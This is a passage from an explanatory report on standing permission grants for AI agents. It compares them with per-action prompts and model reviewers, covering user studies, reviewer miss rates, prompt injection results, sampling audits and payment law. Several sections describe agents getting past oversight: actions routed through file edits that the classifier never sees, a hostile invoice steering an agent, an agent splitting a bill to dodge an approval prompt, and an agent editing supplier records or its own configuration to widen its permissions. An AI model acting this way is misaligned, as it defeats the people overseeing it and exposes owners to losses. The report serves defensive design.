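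The choice should therefore depend on the action, and two proposals in Shaw's survey support this. One Internet-Draft requires a record beforehand for high-risk and denied actions, and another recommends that hooks that only observe generally let calls through. The grant could contain the setting. G-17 would have `"if_unrecorded": "refuse"`, because an invoice can wait an hour and the owner can still pay an urgent one by hand. A grant to search the web could allow the call and leave a marker.

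## Do standing grants protect people better than asking each time?

Even if a server enforces a grant exactly and keeps a complete record of its use, the grant may protect its owner poorly, because protection also depends on which rules people write and how they answer the remaining prompts. In August 2026 Yan tested this and found that people who wrote their own standing rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than people who approved everything by hand. But most of their rules left the decision for later, so the result reflects how people use standing rules more than how well the rules work when they decide an action in advance.

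### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan recruited US residents who didn't work in the software industry and paid each $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The analysis covers 113 people, each of whom supervised an imaginary assistant through one scripted day of e-mail, an airport trip and travel plans.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven belonged to the tasks the user had set, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading the user's bank transactions and reading the user's private messages.

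Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action themselves. Another 44 had help from a language model, which let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The remaining 35 wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four consequence categories, such as spending money and accessing private information. Five of the required actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

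Everyone saw the same plain-language description of each action. Yan also categorized the actions by hand, so errors from the tool-mapping model described earlier couldn't affect the outcome.

| | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
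| Overreach actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, participants who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Testing several differences at once makes it more likely that one will look real by chance. After Yan corrected for six comparisons, the gap with per-action approval remained statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the gap with model review did not (p = 0.068).

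Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked more overreach, but not by refusing everything, since all three groups allowed most of the required actions.

Standing rules cut the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, because people also had to write the rules. The estimated saving was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use, since people write the rules only once. That is plausible, but a single day of 18 actions is too short to show it. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much a design protects people.

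### Most rules postponed the decision

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Each participant faced seven overreach actions, for a total of 245.

| Rule that covered the action | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | 199 | 133, approved by hand | 66, refused by hand |
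| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

In 133 of the 148 cases where overreach went ahead, a person had just approved it. The rules worked as written, so the experiment tests people's willingness to commit in advance more than the strength of enforcement.

When a rule settled whether an action could run, it blocked 31 of 46 overreach actions, or 67%. The rate under per-action approval was 60%, but the two are hard to compare because participants chose which categories to settle. Someone who writes "never" for private information would probably have refused at a prompt too. Ten people wrote that rule, and it produced 20 of the 31 blocks, because the day included two attempts to read private information and both were overreach. In the other three categories, settled rules blocked 11 overreach actions and let 11 run. "Never" rules also blocked 11 required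 actions. To find out whether settled rules protect people, a researcher would have to assign them at random.

The same kind of selection affects the 67% approval rate at the prompts. People who had written "never" got no prompt, so those who were prompted were probably more willing to say yes. But selection can't fully explain the rate. At the approval rate of the group that was asked about every action, 35 people would have accepted about 99 of the 245 actions. The group with its own rules accepted 133 by hand, even though it was asked about only 199.

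Tiredness doesn't explain this either, since these participants saw fewer prompts. The participants with model review saw about as few prompts and approved only 46% of the overreach. Yan didn't collect people's reasons. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already taken precautions, or the groups differed by chance.

The evidence on why people chose "ask" is better. Before the day began, each participant judged two examples from every category, such as a small necessary fee and an optional purchase nobody had requested. In 66 of the 140 pairs, the participant gave the two examples different answers, so a single "allow" or "never" rule would have been wrong for one of them. Participants chose "ask" for 53 of those 66 pairs.

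However, people also avoided committing to a rule when their answers agreed. In 22 pairs they gave the same firm answer twice, either "do it automatically" or "never", yet only 11 of those pairs became the matching rule. Participants were also less firm when they saw a concrete request, approving 24 of 56 overreach actions after earlier answering "never".

Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise and suggests that software show people which future actions a rule would send back to them for approval. After repeated approvals, the software could also propose a narrower rule, such as one that allows automatic messages to one recipient.

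### What limits the result

The day was scripted, and no participant could lose money or files. The four categories were also very broad. A participant could let the assistant spend money but couldn't name payees or set a maximum amount, so the experiment offers little evidence about a grant as narrow as G-17.

Yan assigned only the first wave of participants at random. The own-rules group was small after that wave, so Yan put all later recruits in it, and they make up 19 of its 35 members. Without them, the gaps are larger, at 25.0 points over per-action approval and 19.0 over model review. The later recruits therefore didn't create the result, but the fully randomised comparison includes only 16 people with their own rules.

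The script also determined what counted as "overreach", regardless of what the participant wanted. People approved 98 of the 109 prompts about the call to the airport, and someone who accepts $12 travel insurance may want it. The study measures how often people stopped actions outside the task, and some of those actions would have done no harm.

The reviewing model sent every overreach action to a human. Reviewers in real products approve some of these actions themselves, and a model that did the same here would have protected people less.

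### How carefully do people read prompts?

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while someone who uses a coding agent all day may answer hundreds. People tend to stop paying attention as prompts pile up, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are harmless, so neither figure proves that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they do object when they examine something.

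A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a model rather than the user reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

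Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore made them less likely to refuse, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. None of their own files were at stake in the test environment, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

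Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the contrast with Yan's group that was asked to approve every action, which blocked 60% of the overreach. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read your private messages", and their only job was to supervise. The testers had to spot a dangerous command while doing other work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but can run any code hidden in that script. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both.

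Software practitioners describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% believed that they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so actual attention may be lower. But about 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Software that turned ten hurried approvals into a standing grant would keep allowing actions that the user had never considered carefully.

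### Grants that are too broad

Developers often respond to permission prompts by writing grants that cover far too much. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which are nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder reports that even new users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval.

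The same thing happened inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with `python` (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

These developers made the opposite mistake to Yan's participants. They had a strong reason to stop the prompts and wrote rules that decided nearly everything in advance, while Yan's participants had not yet seen a prompt and left almost every decision for later. Neither group wrote many grants like G-17, with limits that fit a particular job. Yan's participants couldn't, because the software didn't support such grants.

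### How does a model review an action?

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit certain folders but can't freely use the network. When it needs to go beyond these limits, it asks for approval. With Auto-review on, a second agent reads the conversation, relevant tool results and the proposed action, then approves or denies the request and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a safer method or ask the user. Three denials in a row stop its current turn.

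OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its approach as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox keeps the same limits, and the reviewer decides each request separately. If the user overrides a denial, the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reduction in interruptions with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way forward in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three.

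Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions differently. It immediately runs tools that can't change anything, actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, and edits inside the project folder. A classifier checks the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. The classifier's fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage then reasons about the blocked actions.

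### How often does it miss something?

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had flagged the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) isn't consent to overwrite the project's history.

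*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate on AmPermBench, its benchmark of 128 requests with clear goals but deliberately unclear limits. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Of all the actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files inside the project. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

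The 17% and 81% figures come from very different cases, as Ji and colleagues point out, and neither is an error rate for everyday use. The benchmark still shows that a review can cover less than its users suppose. Auto mode's designers expected dangerous actions to go through shell commands, but an agent can often get the same effect by editing a file.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found why the reviewers missed so much. It ran the same benchmark on Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code. The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far, and stronger models didn't consistently do better. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, a user asked the agent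 to delete old files for a range of tickets but didn't mention that it could delete only the user's own files, so a human with the same information would also have had to guess.

Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request, such as a limit to files in the development area that belong to a particular person and component. The reviewers' miss rates for those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents themselves received the statements and ran the tasks again, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

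This is good evidence for writing permissions down, though it comes from ideal conditions. The researchers took each statement from the benchmark's answer key, so it was complete and correct, which a user's own statement might not be. A clear limit also did not always decide the outcome. In one test, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and it approved 16 of them. A decision point that applies G-17 has no such discretion and would not treat €201 as covered, even if the extra euro seemed harmless.

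OpenAI's own figures are more favourable. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. The approval figure mainly shows that the reviewer rarely interrupts, because it was measured on requests that users had approved, and users approve nearly everything. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer.

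Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, compared how well both products resist prompt injection. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two-thirds. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic reports that only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

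### What each design does better

Asking a person works best for rare decisions that depend on details no rule anticipated, if the prompt shows those details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw rows.

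In their study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about requests like this one and simpler ones. Participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with one that quoted the user's original restriction and linked the file to the raw rows. Most of the improvement came from showing more information, since a plain chronological log with the same facts reduced the rate to 32.5%. The further gain from organising those facts was uncertain.

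The fuller prompt also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. That delay is reasonable for a few important requests a day, but hardly for hundreds. A standing grant to send files to the auditor would also have failed in this example, unless its terms covered where a file's contents came from.

Model review works better when an agent takes many varied actions. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. In Yan's experiment, model review also reduced prompts slightly more than people's own rules did, and nobody had to write rules for it. But users can't see in advance which actions a model will allow.

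Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that these often left people to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, yet it created an e-mail draft without asking. Its logs marked the action as needing no approval, and the user could stop this behaviour only by blocking the tool. Codex let users turn its reviewer off, but only for all tools at once.

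A standing grant is better than asking each time when someone can state the limits exactly. The decision point applies the same rule to the thousandth invoice as to the first, and the owner can read that rule beforehand. Deny rules like D-3 may be the most dependable standing rules because they leave no prompt to accept, although they block useful actions when they are too broad.

The owner must also be able to withdraw a grant, but many designs neglect this. Only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Among the commercial products, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, did not let users revoke access to a folder during a session.

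The designs can also work together. In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's rules before its classifier runs, but ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code. OpenAI similarly recommends writing rules for specific commands, such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, rather than one rule for every command that begins with `python`. At the design firm, G-17 would cover the routine invoices and D-3 would block changed account numbers, so the owner would see only the few remaining payments, with enough detail to judge them. This arrangement fits the evidence better than any single design, but none of these studies tested grants as narrow as G-17 with people who wrote them for their own work.

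## Who may create or widen a grant, and who checks its use?

The owner of the design firm wrote G-17, which authorizes spending the firm's own money, so the owner bears the loss if the limits are wrong. In other products, the author of a grant may not be the one who bears the loss. The author could be the user, an administrator, the developer who built the agent, or the agent itself.

| Author | Advantage | Danger | Sensible powers |
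| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | knows what they want, and bears the loss | may write a very broad rule to stop the prompts | grants over their own money, files and messages |
| Administrator | can set the same limits for everyone | may not know the details of the work | grants over the organisation's property, and deny rules that users can't override |
| Developer | knows what each tool can do | benefits when the agent runs without interruption | draft grants for others to approve |
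| Agent | sees which requests keep recurring | may be mistaken, or under an attacker's control | proposals only |

Only someone with authority over the thing at risk should be able to write a grant. The studio manager, who handles courier bills, could write G-22 but couldn't extend it to payroll.

Widening a grant should require the same authority as creating one. Raising a limit, adding a payee, postponing the expiry date and deleting a deny rule all widen what the agent may do. Changing the data that a rule checks can also do this. If the invoice assistant could edit the supplier records, it could change the account number on file for Lindqvist Paper, and D-3 would no longer block a payment to the new account. Narrowing a grant is much safer. The firm could let the assistant suspend G-17 when something looks wrong, since the worst result would be a few extra prompts.

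Organisations also need to record who is responsible for each grant. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table with one row for each type of work an agent does. Each row lists how independently the agent may act, who is accountable for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. Zeltser designed the table for security teams, whose leader owns it, but notes that it would also suit an agent that pays invoices.

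Business and security leaders can divide responsibility for an agent. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome. The head of security should be responsible for the guardrails, including what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. Under this division, the business leader would be the grantor and the head of security would write the deny rules. However, security leaders often don't approve deployments. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of agent deployments, while heads of security have that authority in 15.8% of organisations.

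### When a developer answers for the user

Under the superseded March version of DAAP, a developer's rule can replace the user's consent, even though the user neither writes nor approves the rule.

Such a rule can test the requested scopes, the user, the agent and the time. It doesn't have to name a user, so a rule that lists only scopes would apply to everyone. Kumar intends these rules for "routine low-risk requests", but the section that defines them doesn't explain what counts as low risk or exclude payments. The developer of a travel agent could therefore write a rule that automatically approves `payments:initiate`, which covers payments of any amount, for every customer.

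The developer also controls most of the safeguards. In Kumar's design, the developer sets a grant's budget with their own key, so the company whose agent spends the money also decides whether there is a spending limit. Warnings about unusual behaviour go to the developer too. The user can revoke a grant, but someone who never saw a consent screen may not know the grant exists. The server must offer a way to list a user's active grants, and a product could show that list to the user.

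A developer can more easily justify writing the rules itself when it also employs the users. A firm that builds a scheduling agent for its staff is acting as an administrator, so it may reasonably decide that the agent can read their work calendars. The developer of a consumer product could instead draft a grant with a spending limit and an end date, which each user could edit and approve once.

### Why an agent may propose a grant but not approve it

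An agent is well placed to notice when a grant would help. If the owner has approved six Tern Couriers bills of between €200 and €280, the assistant could propose a limit of €280 for Tern alone. But if the assistant could also approve its own proposal, G-17 would no longer limit what it can do. A misread e-mail or a line of hostile text could then lead it to remove every restriction, whereas under a fixed grant the same mistake can cost no more than the grant allows.

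The assistant should therefore send its proposal to an approval page that it has no credentials to use. The page should build its description from the proposed terms instead of showing the assistant's summary. The owner would see that the limit rises from €200 to €280, for one supplier, until 31 March.

An agent that can edit its own permissions can widen them without anyone's approval. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against this while researchers use coding agents to help build and run large scientific computations on shared computers. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. If it tries to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, the user always gets a prompt. This covers the agent's own configuration and the shell profile (a file of commands that runs when a terminal opens),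 where an unnoticed change could alter which actions need permission. The user must also approve every computation the agent submits, even after turning off prompts for routine shell commands.

This is a sensible default, but it is weaker than keeping the policy on a separate server. The agents run under the user's own account, and Studio relies on each agent's built-in permission mechanism. A user who turns off prompts for shell commands may also weaken the rule about files, because shell commands can write files. The case studies show the approvals working in ordinary use, but none tests an attempt to get around the rule.

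Thareja and colleagues also want evidence before they let agents do more without approval. For example, an agent might one day resubmit a failed computation on its own after repairing it. To find out how often repairs work, Studio asks the user whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem after the new run finishes. The developers had not yet collected any answers when they wrote the paper. In one case study, an agent repaired a computation that reconstructs images of the black hole M87. Two runs had failed, and the third completed all 55 jobs. This is encouraging, but one success is not enough evidence to justify removing the approval.

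### How a valid grant can lead to a bad result

Even if the right person writes a grant and the agent can't change it, the result can still be bad.

Hostile text can steer an agent without taking it outside its limits, as with the forged Marlow Hosting invoice for €195. Narrower limits reduce the possible loss. If Marlow bills the firm €140 once a month, the owner could allow one payment to Marlow per month, of at most €150. The forged invoice would then trigger a prompt, and the most that the assistant could wrongly pay Marlow in the first quarter would fall from €3,000 to €450. However, the owner would also get a prompt whenever Marlow really did charge more than €150.

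Permitted actions can also combine into something nobody approved. If Tern sends a bill for €380, the assistant could pay it in two parts of €190, and the owner would never get the prompt that the €200 limit was meant to trigger. An agent might do this without any attacker, just to finish the job. A limit on total payments, such as €200 per supplier in any seven days, would trigger the prompt at the second payment.

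Combinations of different tools are harder to control. Suppose one grant lets an assistant read the firm's client list and another lets it e-mail suppliers. Each is reasonable alone, but together they let the assistant send the client list outside the firm. One remedy is to require approval for every outgoing message from the time the assistant opens the client list until the session ends. The decision point must then track what the assistant has read, and it will also delay some harmless messages.

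A grant can also remain active after it is no longer needed. If the firm stopped using Tern in January, G-17 would still allow payment of Tern's invoices until 31 March. SecureWorld reports a similar problem with credentials, which stay active after organisations abandon trial projects. An expiry date limits how long this can last, but some events should end or reopen a grant sooner. For instance, removing a supplier from the firm's records should also remove it from G-17. Zeltser's table includes both the events that reopen each decision and the date on which the row expires.

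Expiry dates also help keep organisations from putting off restrictions on an agent, because they set a date in advance. Nandakumara told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

Renewing a grant is a new decision, so it needs the grantor's approval. The owner would probably approve a renewal screen with only a "Renew" button as hurriedly as any other prompt. A better screen would show how much the assistant paid under the grant, which suppliers it never paid and how close it came to each limit, and would offer narrower terms. If the owner does nothing, the grant should lapse. The system would then request approval for each payment, so an owner who forgot to renew would lose some time but no money.

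### Reviewing a grant after use

Nobody sees an automatic approval when it happens, so someone needs to review these approvals later. If every log entry identifies the relevant grant, the server can summarize each grant's use. For G-17, a monthly summary could list the total for each supplier, the largest payment, any requests that went to the owner, and any payments that D-3 blocked. If no payment had exceeded €150 in three months, the owner could lower the limit to €160 and would probably see few extra prompts.

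Alerts can reveal a problem sooner. In DAAP, the server must send a notice when an agent has used 50%, 80% and 100% of a budget, which for G-17 would be €500, €800 and €1,000. DAAP also has five types of alert for unusual behaviour: requests for unfamiliar scopes, a high rate of new tokens, activity at odd hours, a new user, and a long chain of delegation. Paying a single forged invoice during office hours would trigger none of these. An alert about two payments to the same supplier in one week might be more useful to the owner.

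Whoever receives an alert should be able to withdraw the grant. At the design firm, that is the owner, not the company that built the assistant. Kumar's behaviour alerts are only advisory and must not delay issuing a token, so they can't replace a limit.

The firm should also remove any grant that has matched nothing for 90 days, because it saves no prompts but remains available to an attacker. This would sometimes remove a grant for a yearly bill, but the owner would then face only one extra prompt a year. Deny rules need different treatment, because a rule such as D-3 might match nothing for years and still be worth keeping for the one time it does.

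### What a random sample can show

Summaries and alerts can miss errors that look like normal payments. To find those errors, a reviewer can pick automatically approved payments at random and check each against outside evidence, such as proof that the goods arrived. Outside evidence is needed because re-running the decision would only confirm that the payment fitted the grant.

Suppose a large company's agents made 20,000 payments under standing grants last year. A reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is:

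```text
chance of no errors in 300 = (1 - p)^300

if p = 1%:   0.99^300 = 0.049, or about 5%
```

If 1% or more of the payments were wrong, the reviewer would have had at most about a 5% chance of finding no errors. This is what "95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%" means. Dividing 3 by the number of payments checked gives a quick estimate of the 1% limit.

| Payments checked, with no errors | Error rate is probably below |
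| --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even at an error rate just below 1%, nearly 200 of 20,000 payments would be wrong. The company could probably accept that if each error cost a few euros.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch rare, severe errors. If two of the 20,000 payments were disastrous, a random sample of 300 would have about a 97% chance of missing both. To show that such errors affect fewer than one payment in 10,000, the reviewer would need to check about 30,000 payments without finding one, which is more payments than the company made. The company should therefore rely on strict limits before payment to prevent severe errors. It can also review every large payment and sample only the small ones.

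The 1% figure also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who notices only half of them can conclude only that the rate is below about 2%. If a reviewer who recognises every error finds one in the 300, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The result applies only to the period sampled, so the company needs a new sample if it widens the grants or changes the agent's model.

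G-17 covers so few payments that the owner can simply check them all.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah gives an AI system more authority in stages. The system, from the company Nolla Health, can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of review:

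| Patients | What the physician does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | approves each prescription before it goes out |
| 101 to 500 | reviews each decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | checks a weekly sample |

During the first stage, the AI only proposes prescriptions. From the 101st patient on, it acts under something like a standing grant. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the state added two other AI pilots at the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans.

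Different parties proposed and approved this authority. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company submitted a proposal and a safety protocol, and the state's AI office granted relief from certain rules in consultation with the licensing division. The relief lasts twelve months from the day the service opens and covers only what the proposal describes. The state says it is not endorsing the technology.

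If each patient gets one prescription and the physicians find no errors in the first 100, the error rate is probably below 3%. After 500 without an error, it is probably below 0.6%. Both figures assume that later patients resemble the early ones. Even if they do, an error that seriously harms one patient in 5,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The short list of treatments probably does more to prevent such harm than the reviews.

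The weekly samples would also take time to produce strong evidence. A physician checking 20 prescriptions a week would take 15 weeks to reach 300, and the company might update the AI in the meantime. The number of patients treated is a weak reason to reduce supervision unless the reviews also go well. A serious error or a major change to the system should return the AI to the first stage.

### How many organisations can check their agents?

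In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported by Zorz in October 2026, 70% said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, identifies the publisher as Illumio, where Nandakumara works, and adds that the respondents came from ten markets. Lagonsin does not name a polling company, give the survey dates or explain how respondents were chosen. The respondents described their own employers, and Illumio benefits from concern about weak limits because it sells software that limits which systems can connect to one another.

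The 70% could include organisations that had delegated only a single type of decision, and the figure doesn't show whether a written grant, a reviewing model or nothing at all had replaced human approval. Written limits may be uncommon, since only 25% of respondents named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Others may use such limits without ranking them in the top two. A more worrying finding is that 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision.

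Other surveys in 2026 found similar problems, though they asked different questions:

- Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.
- In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 94% of enterprises trusted that their agents didn't have excessive permissions, but only 33% enforced this.
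- In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% saw a gap in how their organisations approve and control AI, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*.
- Forty per cent of organisations struggle to retrace what their agents did, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*.

Security vendors published or sponsored several of these surveys, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. If the 49% figure is roughly right, about half of these organisations couldn't rely on random sampling, because an action missing from the log can't appear in the sample.

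## Does approval in advance satisfy the law?

A standing grant raises three legal questions: whether the grantor authorised the action, whether a human took enough part in the decision, and whether the operator kept adequate records. G-17 does fairly well on all three, partly because the EU's strictest rules don't cover an agent that pays invoices. A grant that lets an agent turn down job applicants is much harder to defend, because the applicants bear the consequences but didn't write the grant. The answers vary between countries, and courts have decided few cases about AI agents.

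### Did the owner authorise the payment?

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long accepted general authority given in advance. A landlord can appoint a manager to collect rents and order repairs. Each repair contract then binds the landlord, even if the landlord did not know about that repair.

An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because it isn't a legal person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly held in 2012, in a dispute over an online flight booking, that a declaration sent through an automated system comes from the person or company that uses the system. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two programs form a contract even if no individual has reviewed its terms.

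In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), trading software made sales at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer knew from the writing of the software up to the trades. A court that applied this reasoning to G-17 would ask what the owner knew when writing the grant, and whether the owner later learned of a problem and left the grant in force.

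Suppose the firm cancels its hosting at the end of February, but Marlow Hosting bills it another €140 in March and the assistant pays. The payment fits every term of G-17, although the owner would have refused it. A human employee who knew about the cancellation would have had no authority to pay, because under the Restatement an agent must read instructions in light of what the principal evidently wants. The firm could hold that employee responsible, but it can't sue software, so it has to recover the money from Marlow or claim against the assistant's developer, whose contract may limit the developer's liability. If neither works, the firm bears the loss.

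Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, and the payer can consent to a series of payments in advance. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, but not an authorised one that the payer regrets. A new regulation is due to replace the directive.

The payer gives this consent in a form agreed with the bank. G-17 is weaker than it looks because it is an arrangement between the owner and the firm's own software, not with the bank. If the assistant used the firm's bank credentials to pay €2,600, the bank would receive a valid order and could argue that the firm had authorised it. A variable recurring payment avoids this dispute because its limits are part of the consent that the bank holds.

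Under Regulation E, a US consumer protection rule, a consumer who gives someone the means to use an account is liable for that person's transfers, even those the consumer never allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

The EU directive has one rule that lets payers claim refunds for payments that matched their consent. It applies when the payee started the payment, the consent didn't fix the exact amount, and the amount exceeds what the payer could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to claim. This might help someone whose shopping agent lets a merchant charge their card. It wouldn't help the design firm, which sends its own transfers. Banks can also exclude the rule in contracts with businesses.

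| What happened | Did the owner authorise it? | Who probably bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marlow bills €140 for a cancelled service and the assistant pays | Yes, by the wording of G-17 | The firm, unless Marlow repays it |
| The assistant exceeds G-17 with credentials that the bank accepts | Not under G-17, but perhaps under the agreement with the bank | The firm, unless it can recover from the payee or developer |
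| A thief steals the credentials and pays a stranger | No | The bank, unless the firm was grossly negligent or had agreed to weaker protection |

Consent also doesn't remove the bank's duty to check who is paying. EU law usually requires two-factor authentication for an online transfer, so the bank could ask the owner to confirm the €140 payment on a phone even though G-17 covers it. Registering the three suppliers with the bank as trusted payees may avoid this.

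### Was a human involved enough?

The owner may give the firm's own money as little attention as they choose, but the law requires more attention when an agent's decisions affect other people.

Suppose Tern Couriers uses an agent to screen applications from drivers. The personnel manager writes a standing grant that lets the agent reject anyone without a driving licence. The agent reads each application and, if it finds no licence, sends a rejection that nobody at Tern sees.

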